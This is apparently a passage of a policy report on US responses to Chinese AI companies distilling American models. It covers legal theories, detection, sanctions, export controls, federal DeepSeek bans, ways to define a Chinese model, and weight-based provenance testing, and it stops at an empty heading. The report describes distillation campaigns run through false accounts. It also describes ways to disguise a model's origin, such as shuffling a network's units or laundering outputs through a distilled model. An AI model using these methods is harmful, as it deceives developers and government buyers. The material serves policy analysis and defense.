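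The most detailed accusation came on September 8, 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (AA26-251A). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also listed the American models that each company had used, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

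The lists make the advisory more specific than anything the White House had published, but some entries don't seem to fit the dates the agencies gave. According to the agencies, DeepSeek used a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, yet the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the period they gave.

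Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download, so Moonshot would not have needed an OpenAI account to collect that model's answers. These oddities do not undermine the central accusation, which agrees with Anthropic's evidence, but they are a reason not to treat every entry as established.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek itself had said the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research, including work on data.

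### The Chinese response

China's embassy in Washington responded to the April memorandum by saying it opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies by the U.S." (Michigan Public, 2026). Embassy spokesperson Liu Pengyu added that China attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property.

Chinese officials were more specific in private meetings with US Commerce Department officials in Chengdu in July. The US officials warned that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that did constitute theft, but made no concrete commitments.

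Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though they do not tell companies to distill American models. The documents are consistent with the American agencies' claim that Beijing probably knew what was happening, but they don't show that the government organized it.

### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, and the September advisory calls it the core of the six companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". AsiaOne reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing distillation as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

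Neither side has offered a measurement of how much distillation helped. The agencies inferred its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those show how much the companies wanted the data, but the data may have made only a modest difference. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the American models' outputs and compare the results, but only the Chinese companies have what is needed to run it.

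If we assume that each of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted produced roughly 1,000 tokens of useful text, the total would be 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3's main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 900 times as many. So most of a Chinese model's knowledge of language and the world must come from other sources. Distillation on this scale is useful mainly in the later stages of training, when a developer trains a model to reason, write code and use tools.

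However, distillation is more important than its share of tokens suggests, because the later stages of training greatly affect how useful a model is, and good examples for them are expensive to produce. Human experts might charge hundreds of dollars to write a solution to a difficult programming problem. By comparison, all 16 billion tokens would cost $240,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million, not counting the prompts.

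Both sides could be partly right. A company with a strong base model might have produced a good chatbot without distillation, but later and at greater cost. A company with a weak base model would probably not have caught up even with millions of answers from Claude.

Training on another model's answers can take little computing power, which weakens Anthropic's claim that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because extraction at scale requires advanced chips. The American company's chips generate the answers, and the 757 H100s that a data center can rent to a Chinese customer without a license could train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on 16 billion tokens in under four hours. Anthropic's argument is stronger for training the base model, which takes far more computing power, and for reinforcement learning, in which the student has to make many attempts at each task.

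### Whether "theft" is the right word

Kratsios and other officials call large-scale covert distillation theft, while Reuters reports that distillation is not illegal. Both statements are defensible, because the legality depends on how a company got the model's answers and what it had agreed to. Four areas of law are relevant.

Developers' clearest claim is for breach of contract, a civil wrong that lawyers do not ordinarily call theft. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict it unless the company gives permission. If a customer accepts the terms and then trains a rival model on the developer's outputs, the developer can close the account and sue for damages. But it would have to prove its losses and then collect from a company that may have no assets in the United States. The terms also bind only those who accept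 them. If a customer posts a million answers online, another company that finds them and trains on them has not broken any contract.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A closed model's weights very likely qualify, but a distiller receives only text that the developer sells to the public. The law also permits reverse engineering, which fairly describes studying a product's outputs to build something similar.

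Developers have some good replies. Opening accounts under false identities is misrepresentation, which the law treats as an improper way to obtain a secret. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that copying a very large part of a database could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up the individual entries. A developer could similarly argue that millions of answers reveal something that no single answer does. The analogy is imperfect because Compulife's database existed before anyone copied it, while a model writes each answer on request. The developer's case would be stronger if the copied material were reasoning that it hides from its customers.

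**Copyright** is probably a developer's weakest claim. US copyright law protects works by human authors, and a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that a machine cannot be the author. Developers' terms also commonly give customers whatever rights exist in the outputs. Even where copyright applies, it does not protect a method of solving a problem.

American developers also have a reason not to push this argument. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that they face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organizations who object to the use of their work in training. A ruling that nobody may train on another party's text without permission would hurt American developers far more than it would help them. A company can consistently defend training on published books while objecting to false accounts, but it then has to base its complaint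 on the false accounts.

**Computer access.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding one's authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on exceeding authorized access does not cover someone who is entitled to see information but uses it for a forbidden purpose. A customer with a valid account who trains a rival model on the answers therefore probably does not violate the Act. Prosecutors would have a better case against someone who used a false identity after the developer refused to serve that person's company or country, because the developer never authorized the access.

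"Theft" is a poor description of distillation in general and a disputable one for the campaigns that Anthropic and the government describe. If the accounts of false identities are accurate, the companies obtained a service by deception, which is wrong whatever the status of the outputs. Calling this theft also implies that a model's abilities are property, which American law has not clearly accepted. The Commerce officials in Chengdu said that some of the activity *could* amount to theft, which was closer to the legal position than the public statements were.

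### Refusing Chinese-owned customers

A developer can refuse to sell to companies that are likely to distill its models. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. This restriction resembles the headquarters test for advanced chips, but it is Anthropic's own policy.

The policy also blocks companies that have no plans to build a model. A Chinese clothing company's office in Singapore, for example, cannot buy Claude to translate its catalog. The developer loses the sale, and the customer may well choose a Chinese model instead.

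The policy also failed to keep out the three companies, which held 16 million exchanges with Claude even though Anthropic did not offer them service. A refusal based on ownership works only if the developer knows who owns the customer, and a customer intent on distillation will not volunteer this. The policy still has some value because it forces such a customer to deceive the developer, which strengthens the developer's legal position.

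Better customer checks could reduce this kind of copying. Anthropic says it has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, where it found the most abuse. Requiring documents from every customer would be more thorough, but it would burden students and small companies, and some people would object to giving a chatbot company a copy of their passport. Checks also cannot show what a verified customer later does with the answers.

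### Detecting distillation and altering the answers

Developers can also look for suspicious behavior. Anthropic has built software to find patterns such as hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of similar requests for help with data analysis, each of which would be unremarkable on its own. The September advisory recommends watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage.

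Accounts that distill a model are hard to pick out because nearly all customers are innocent. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are distilling its model, and its detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 22,800 distillers and 99,760 ordinary customers, so more than four out of five flagged accounts would be innocent. The numbers are invented except for the 24,000, which is Anthropic's count, but any detector for rare behavior has this problem. Looking at groups of accounts should help, because ordinary customers seldom coordinate.

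These mistakes matter more because NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards with a similar purpose that do not affect legitimate customers. A customer whose account is wrongly closed finds out and can complain, but a hospital or an engineering firm that receives subtly degraded answers may never know. A developer could limit the harm by keeping the answers correct and changing only features that matter for training, such as how much reasoning the model displays.

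Companies already use these defenses, but the evidence suggests they have not been enough. Anthropic described its detection systems in February 2026. The advisory reports that Moonshot still extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, and that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Just Security also concludes that private technical defenses have been insufficient. The defenses may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how much Moonshot and Z.AI would have collected without them.

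Partly effective defenses hinder some kinds of distillation more than others. If defenses had stopped 90% of the exchanges Anthropic counted, the Chinese companies would still have had 1.6 million, or about 150 times as many examples as the Shanghai researchers used. That would be plenty for teaching a narrow skill, but the loss would be a more serious handicap for a company trying to match a leading model across many subjects.

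Developers could detect more copying by sharing information, because a company blocked by one may turn to another. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. However, competitors who agree on which customers to refuse may violate antitrust law. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a proposed bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports on another proposal, from October, for the government's standards agency, NIST, to write guidance for companies. Guidance would cost little, but it would mainly help smaller developers, since the largest ones already know more about these campaigns than NIST does.

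### Sanctions on companies that distill

Congress is also considering penalties. On April 15, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Under the bill, the government would assess "model extraction attacks", publish a list of those responsible and could impose sanctions on them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 (IAPS, *AI Distillation Attacks*), and in June its text also went to the House Rules Committee (2026) as a proposed amendment.

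Senators of both parties introduced a similar bill, the BLADE Act, on August 5, according to the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026). Both bills are pending. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026) list model weights and architectures among the things foreigners acquire through extraction attacks. Distillation provides neither, so the drafters seem to have grouped it with the theft of weights.

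The June version of the House bill describes training as legitimate if it complies with the developer's terms of service or other contracts. This protects ordinary distillation but gives private companies considerable influence over who can face federal sanctions. A developer could turn a foreign competitor's lawful research into a possible "attack" by tightening its terms. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) calls the bill a strong starting point but wants changes so that it does not discourage legitimate research. The bill could, for example, require deception or a minimum volume in addition to a breach of terms.

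The government could act under existing law as well. IAPS recommends considering the Entity List and the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, while Just Security favors the Entity List together with a new sanctions order under emergency powers. They would have different effects:

- Listing a company on the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy chips and other American goods. It would not clearly block API access, which BIS has traditionally not treated as an export.
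- Sanctions under emergency powers could prohibit Americans from doing business with the company at all, including selling it API access.
- The intellectual-property law applies to the theft of trade secrets, so the government would first have to decide that distillation qualifies.

Any of these would hurt a company that does business worldwide, like Alibaba, more than one that earns its money inside China. They would also be more likely than closing accounts to provoke Chinese retaliation. A company already using false identities could keep using them after it was sanctioned.

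### Treating API access as an export

The most far-reaching proposal is to require an export license for API access. The Commerce Department briefly tried this in June 2026, for reasons unrelated to distillation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a June 12 letter that required Anthropic to get a license before giving access to its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Researchers had reportedly found a way to bypass the models' safeguards and access their full hacking abilities.

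The letter was of the "is-informed" type, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it needs a license for particular transactions. Commerce relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers to require a license for every foreigner. The letter also conflicted with BIS's 2009, 2011 and 2014 opinions on cloud services.

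Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. On June 26 Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. DW reports that Commerce then lifted the controls on both models about three weeks after the original letter, once Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government.

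The episode was a poor test of a permanent system, because a developer with a year to prepare could build the necessary checks. But it showed how demanding a rule covering all foreigners would be, since the developer would have to determine the nationality of every user, including individual employees of its American business customers.

It also left the legal question open. Congress could settle it with the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorize BIS to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown sees the pending bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority now, although Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency already claims. If the bill passed, BIS would still have to write a rule identifying the models it covered, because it just repealed its only classification for model weights. Mayer Brown suggests using a temporary category that BIS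 keeps for items it has not yet classified.

BIS could adopt a narrower, much less burdensome rule that requires a license only when a developer knowingly gives a company headquartered in China more than a certain number of tokens, much as the November rule does for rented chips. It would bind developers and resellers that are still willing to serve these customers, and give a company like Anthropic some assurance that its rivals were not picking up the sales it refused. But it would do little about the campaigns that prompted the complaints, since Anthropic did not knowingly serve those customers. It also would not affect distillation from open-weight models, including American ones, because anyone can download them and generate as many answers as they like.

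## Which Chinese models the US government has barred, and how it defines them

While Commerce worked on rules to keep American technology from Chinese companies, other parts of the government decided which Chinese models federal offices could use. By October 2026, DeepSeek was banned at civilian, defense and intelligence agencies. The bans also apply to government contractors, but the civilian order does not stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

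### The supply-chain law behind the civilian ban

In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told federal agencies to stop using products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. According to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, that directive led to the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which created a regular procedure for such bans:

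1. Someone inside or outside the government refers a supplier or product to the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which has members from several agencies.
2. The council reviews public and secret information. It can recommend exclusion, which means that agencies stop buying the product, or removal, which means that they also get rid of what they have.
3. The company has 30 days to respond to the recommendation.
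4. One of three officials decides whether to issue an order. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

A company can challenge an order in the federal appeals court in Washington, but Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) describes the company's options as limited.

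The government did not use this power for years. The Director of National Intelligence issued the first order, which concerned Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) reports that the order took effect on July 11, 2025, and the Director published it that September.

### What the DHS order requires

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 against DeepSeek on July 24, 2026, according to the copy quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates Mullin's letter to June 26. DHS published the order in the Federal Register on October 20, so by either account the ban was in force for months before the public knew about it.

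The order covers 102 agencies, including the Treasury and the Departments of Justice, State and Agriculture, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). It does not cover their national security systems or systems that hold the most restricted intelligence.

Agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and must keep their products off approved-product lists and government shopping sites. They must also immediately remove those products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Bot Mutiny mentions the third-party products only in the removal requirement. Read literally, this would let an agency buy such a product but then require the agency to remove it, so purchasing officers will presumably avoid third-party products as well.

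An agency can ask for an exception if it has a "compelling justification", such as a mission it could not otherwise carry out. CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS, decides whether to grant it. Agencies have to apply within 60 days of the order's issuance, but DHS did not explain when the 60 days began. If they began on July 24, the deadline was September 22, four weeks before publication. If they began on October 20, agencies have until December 19.

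Until an agency has removed everything, DHS encourages it to monitor traffic in and out of its network, limit how data can leave and flag unusual activity.

The order probably changed little inside the agencies. ChinaTechNews found no public disclosure that any of them had been using DeepSeek in its operations, and *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department and the Navy had already restricted it in 2025. Contractors may have more to do. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the ban extends to the agencies' prime contractors and subcontractors, some of whom may not know which models their own suppliers use.

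DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer that DHS named. A civilian agency can still buy a product that runs on Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi without violating this order. To bar those models the same way, the government would have to repeat the procedure for each company.

### The reasons DHS gave

Mullin's main concern was data, because DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the government has broad legal authority to access private companies' systems. People who open an account give DeepSeek personal information, and the company may also track their devices. A federal employee could send sensitive material to China by asking the app for help with a memo. Mullin wrote that such information could yield "actionable intelligence" about Americans or government programs.

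His other concern was that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." He cited research by the security company NowSecure, which found several critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

Mullin did not mention distillation, although OpenAI and Anthropic had made their accusations in February. The advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI came out in September, six weeks after his order. The 2018 law may explain the omission, because it concerns the risk that someone will use a product to spy on the buyer, steal its data or sabotage its systems. Copying a competitor's model may be unfair to the competitor, but it does not make the product dangerous to customers.

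The two reasons do not cover the same products. The concern about data applies to what Mullin called "DeepSeek-hosted instances". An agency that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own computers sends nothing to DeepSeek, and it isn't affected by the iPhone app's vulnerabilities, which are in the app's code. The only remaining concern for that agency is that the weights or accompanying files could be unsafe, which Mullin raised with less support than his other points. Johnson adds that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too.

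Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security", a phrase Chinese officials often use about American technology restrictions.

### The December 2025 provisions on defense and intelligence systems

Congress had already restricted the systems that DHS left out. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), an annual defense law, has two relevant provisions. The president signed it into law as Public Law 119-60 on December 18, 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

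**Section 1532** gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days, until January 17, 2026, to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from Defense Department systems and devices, according to the text in AGORA's *Guidance and Prohibition on Use of Certain Artificial Intelligence*. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes the main target as DeepSeek and its parent, the investment firm High Flyer.

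The definition also includes AI systems that are domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or subject to foreign influence or control, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* likewise describes a ban on systems from those four countries. Contractors cannot use covered AI in their work for the department, and the Secretary can grant waivers case by case, for purposes including scientific research.

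**Section 6604**, "Prohibition on use of DeepSeek on intelligence community systems", covers the intelligence agencies. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, the section gives the Director of National Intelligence 60 days, or until February 16, 2026, to develop the first standards and guidelines. It applies to a "covered application". A separate Senate bill with a similar purpose, S. 765, defines that term as the DeepSeek application or any successor from High Flyer or a company High Flyer owns, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*.

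The government has defined the barred models in two ways. Section 6604 and the DHS order only name a company, while section 1532 names a company and adds a category. As a result, the Pentagon may have to remove an Alibaba model that the Treasury is free to use.

Congress could instead tie a ban to an existing list. The Defense Department has to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" every year until 2030. According to the June 2026 Federal Register notice, a company must operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, to be on it. Buyers can easily check such a list, but a Chinese developer that only posts its weights online might not meet the condition, even if many Americans download them.

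### State bans

Several states acted before the federal government did. Texas, New York and Virginia had banned DeepSeek from state government devices by mid-February 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas were then considering bills that would also have covered other Chinese models.

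Virginia's order shows how far such a ban can go. The governor signed it on February 11, 2025. His reasons included unencrypted data, weak safeguards and possible access by the Chinese government, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. The order bans DeepSeek on the state's wireless networks as well as its devices, and the network ban applies to everyone. A visitor to a state office violates the order if she opens the app on her own phone over the office Wi-Fi, but not if she uses her phone company's network.

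### Five ways to define a Chinese model

A ban on "Chinese AI" sounds simple, but AI products often combine work from several companies and countries. A regulator could look at five different ties to China:

- **Headquarters:** where the developer is headquartered.
- **Ownership:** who ultimately owns the developer.
- **Hosting:** where the computers that run the model are.
- **Starting model:** whose weights the developer began with.
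- **Training outputs:** whose models wrote the answers that the developer used as training data.

Four products show how the results differ. The first is DeepSeek's own app. The second is DeepSeek-R1 on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which began offering the model in January 2025. Microsoft runs the weights on its own computers, so customers can use R1 on an American server without dealing with DeepSeek.

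The third is R1 1776, which the American search company Perplexity released in February 2025. Perplexity took the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and trained them further so that the model would answer questions about subjects that China censors. The last is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by training Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on about 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1.

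The table shows whether each test finds a tie to China. It assumes that the last two products run on American servers.

| Test | DeepSeek's app | R1 on Azure | R1 1776 | R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hosting | Yes | No | No | No |
| Starting model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes, through R1 | Yes |
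| *Barred by the DHS order?* | *Yes* | *Yes* | *Very probably* | *Yes* |

#### Headquarters and ownership

A buyer can usually look up a developer's headquarters in a few minutes, but the rule has to specify whose headquarters matter. If it is based on the seller's headquarters instead of the developer's, DeepSeek's R1 on Azure counts as an American product, because the customer's contract is with Microsoft.

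A Chinese company could set up a new firm in Singapore, transfer its research staff to it and have it release the next model. An ownership test would still link the new firm to its Chinese parent, which is why BIS considers a chip buyer's ultimate parent as well as its own headquarters. Conversely, a model developed at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing would have an American owner.

Ownership is harder to check, and a rule based on it needs a cutoff. BIS set the cutoff at 50% for affiliates of companies on its Entity List. Section 1532, as WilmerHale describes it, refers to influence or control, which could cover a much smaller stake. An American startup with a Chinese investor holding 15% of its shares might have to prove that the investor has no influence over how it trains its models.

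#### Hosting

The hosting test best addresses the concern that federal data will reach China, because prompts go wherever the model runs. It therefore allows R1 on Azure but bars DeepSeek's app. It does not protect against a hidden flaw in the weights, which would be the same on any computer.

A model's hosting location can change without the customer noticing. A company that sells access to a model may send customers' requests to Virginia for most of the day and to Hong Kong when its American servers are full. A customer would need a contract that forbids this and some way to check where requests are sent.

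#### Starting model

A fine-tuned model keeps most of what was in the original weights, including any flaw that the further training did not remove. That is the best reason to treat R1 1776 as a DeepSeek product even though an American company fine-tuned it. But the test does not cover R1-Distill-Llama-70B, although DeepSeek trained it and chose its training data.

Enough further training can turn a model into a different one, so this test also needs a cutoff. A ban on Chinese models could stop counting a model as Chinese once its additional training exceeds the 25% limit used in the 2025 control on model weights. For a model that started from DeepSeek-V3, the cutoff would be about 8 × 10^23 operations. This would be easy to apply if the developer kept good records. But a particular flaw could survive a great deal of training on unrelated subjects, so regulators could not tell from the amount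 of training whether the flaw had been removed.

#### Training outputs

This test covers all four products, but also many others, such as Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron models. Nvidia, an American company, built them from another American company's open weights, and customers can run them on American computers. But Nvidia's training data included reasoning examples written by DeepSeek-R1, so the models fail this test while passing the other four. DeepSeek's license for R1 explicitly allows this use, and other American developers have done the same.

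If US agencies are right that DeepSeek trained on answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini, then its models have the same kind of tie to the US under this test, though few people would call them American.

Combining two of the tests works better than using any single one. A rule that covers a model if either its developer or its starting model is Chinese would cover all four products in the table but not Llama-Nemotron. This rule would be too strict for an agency worried only about data, because it would bar R1 on Azure, but it is a reasonable definition for an agency also worried about flaws in the weights. A seller can be expected to know both who developed a model and which model it was built from.

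### What "developed using DeepSeek implementations" may cover

DHS may have intended something like this combination. The first part of its definition is a company and its affiliates, and the second is the phrase about third-party products. "Implementation" is an odd word to use about a model. In software, it usually means a piece of code that carries out a design. The phrase has at least five possible meanings, from narrow to broad:

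1. Products that run a DeepSeek model, such as a help-desk chatbot that sends its questions to R1 on Azure.
2. Products whose developer started from DeepSeek's weights, such as R1 1776.
3. Products whose developer trained a model on DeepSeek's outputs, such as Llama-Nemotron.
4. Products that contain DeepSeek's other published software. In 2025 DeepSeek released several code libraries that make models run faster, and widely used programs for running AI models have adopted some of them.
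5. Products whose programmers used DeepSeek as a tool, for example to find a bug.

Journalists have read the phrase in different ways. Woollacott describes the ban as covering "any technology built with the aid of the company's AI models", which is close to the fifth meaning. ChinaTechNews refers to applications built on DeepSeek's technical solutions, which seems closer to the first two.

The first two meanings are the most plausible. A product that runs DeepSeek's model or a modified version of it can have any flaw in DeepSeek's weights, and such flaws are one of the two dangers Mullin described. The order also requires agencies to remove the products immediately, which makes sense only if agencies can identify them.

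The fourth and fifth meanings have some security justification, since a malicious library or code written by a compromised model could be as dangerous as a flawed chatbot. But the fourth could force an agency to remove an American model because of the software used to run it. The fifth would cover any product if even one of its programmers had ever asked DeepSeek a question, so an agency that applied it strictly would have trouble keeping any modern software.

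The third meaning is the hardest to dismiss, because "developed using" is a natural way to describe training on a model's outputs. Enforcing it would be very disruptive. Compliance could also be impossible, since people have posted a huge number of DeepSeek's answers online and any developer that uses recent web pages has probably trained on some. DHS could resolve most of this by publishing a short definition limited to products that run DeepSeek's weights or weights derived from them.

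### How a vendor could show that it complies

Contractors have to work out their obligations from general procurement rules. The standard contract clause, FAR 52.204-30, forbids a contractor to supply a banned product or use one in its work on the contract. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that the contractor also has to check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders during the contract. In the current overhaul of the procurement rules, DHS has moved the underlying prohibition to the same part as the bans on Kaspersky, TikTok and certain Chinese telecommunications equipment.

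The clause does not define "use". The National Law Review complained during the Acronis case that contractors were left to guess. If an analyst at a consulting firm asks DeepSeek to explain a statistical term while working on a report for the Department of Agriculture, it is unclear whether the firm has used DeepSeek to perform the contract. If the analyst uses DeepSeek for a private client, the clause probably does not apply.

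The National Law Review recommends that contractors make a "reasonable inquiry" into what they sell and use. Under the procurement rules, this means looking at the information a company already has, and it does not require an outside audit. For an AI product, a careful vendor could do the following:

1. List every model the product can call, including those that its suppliers call. Some services send each request to whichever model is cheapest at that moment, so the vendor may have to turn off certain models.
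2. For each model, write down the developer, the starting model and the location of the servers. Developers usually name the starting model on an open model's download page.
3. Keep a digital fingerprint of each weight file, computed with a standard formula that gives a completely different result if anyone changes the file.
4. Get the same information from suppliers in writing, with a promise to report changes.

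This would satisfy the first two meanings of the phrase. For the third, the vendor would also need to know which models produced the training data, and a vendor that buys access to a closed model usually can't find this out. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls third-party implementations a major tracking challenge. Agencies have a similar problem, because an agency that buys a document-search program can't see which model the program uses.

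### Detecting which model a product came from

An agency that doubts a vendor's records could try to test the product. How well this works depends mostly on whether the tester can get the weights.

With both sets of weights, the comparison is fairly easy. Fine-tuning usually changes each number only a little, while two developers who train separate models end up with completely different numbers. The tester can treat a block of weights from one model as a long list **a** and the matching block from the other as a list **b**, and calculate their cosine similarity:

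**cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)**

Here **a · b** is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and |a| is the length of **a** as a vector. The answer is 1 if the lists are identical except for scale. If they are unrelated, it typically differs from 0 by only about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of weights. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, that is 1/4,096, or about 0.0002.

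If a company fine-tunes the model and changes the block by *r* times its original length, in a direction unrelated to the original weights, the similarity becomes 1/√(1 + *r*²). If *r* is 5%, this is 0.999. Even if *r* is 50%, which would be an enormous change for fine-tuning, it is 0.89. Both values are far above 0.0002.

A company could try to hide a model's origin by shuffling the units within a layer of the neural network. The units have no natural order, so the model behaves exactly as before if the company adjusts the neighboring layers to match. The simple comparison would then find almost no similarity. A good tester can undo the shuffling by looking for the best match between units, but this takes more work, and there are other ways to disguise a model.

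Similarity also does not show which model was copied from the other. Any two fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model resemble each other because both are built on the same Meta model. The tester has to compare a product with many possible source models and consider when each was released.

People can dispute the results of a test for whether one model was derived from another, even when the weights are public. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed, based on patterns in the weights, that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied it. If a government bars products based on such a test, vendors will probably hire their own experts to contest the result.

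Often the tester can only send prompts and read the answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this situation, which checks whether two models choose the same next token more often than unrelated models do. In trials on more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged really were derived. But the models had at most 4 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, and the vendors were not trying to hide anything. An agency could reasonably ask for a vendor's records based on such a result, but one wrong accusation in every ten or twenty is too many to justify canceling a contract.

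Distillation is much harder to detect than fine-tuning. The student model has its own weights, so comparing them with the teacher's doesn't reveal the link. Comparing weights would show that R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a version of Llama, but not that it was trained on R1's answers. Testers can check the student's answers for phrases or unusual mistakes typical of the teacher, but a model can also pick these up from web pages. When DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, it sometimes told users that it was ChatGPT. That could mean that DeepSeek had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, or only that its web data contained a lot of them.

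An American vendor could take advantage of this by using DeepSeek-R1 to write several hundred thousand examples, training Llama on them and selling the result to a civilian agency as a model with an American developer and an American starting model. If DHS adopts the third meaning of its phrase, that product would be illegal, but the agency would have little chance of proving it from the model alone. It would need the vendor's records, testimony from a former employee or the bills for the computers that ran R1. A vendor that lies takes a serious risk, because the False Claims Act makes contractors who knowingly deceive the government pay three times its losses and gives whistleblowers a share of the money.

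## Legal powers that could reach private use of Chinese models

A federal agency can refuse to use DeepSeek because the agency is the customer. To stop a private company from using a Chinese model, the government needs legal power over what that company installs on its own computers.

The 2025 control on model weights is a poor starting point for restricting private use of Chinese models, because it applied only to exports, reexports and transfers abroad. Someone in the United States who downloads a Chinese model does none of these, so BIS could not restrict the download just by changing which countries the rule names.

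To see what each power can do, suppose an insurance company in Ohio downloads Moonshot's Kimi K3 from an American website, trains it further on old claims, and runs it on its own computers. The company pays Moonshot nothing and sends it no data.

### The Entity List

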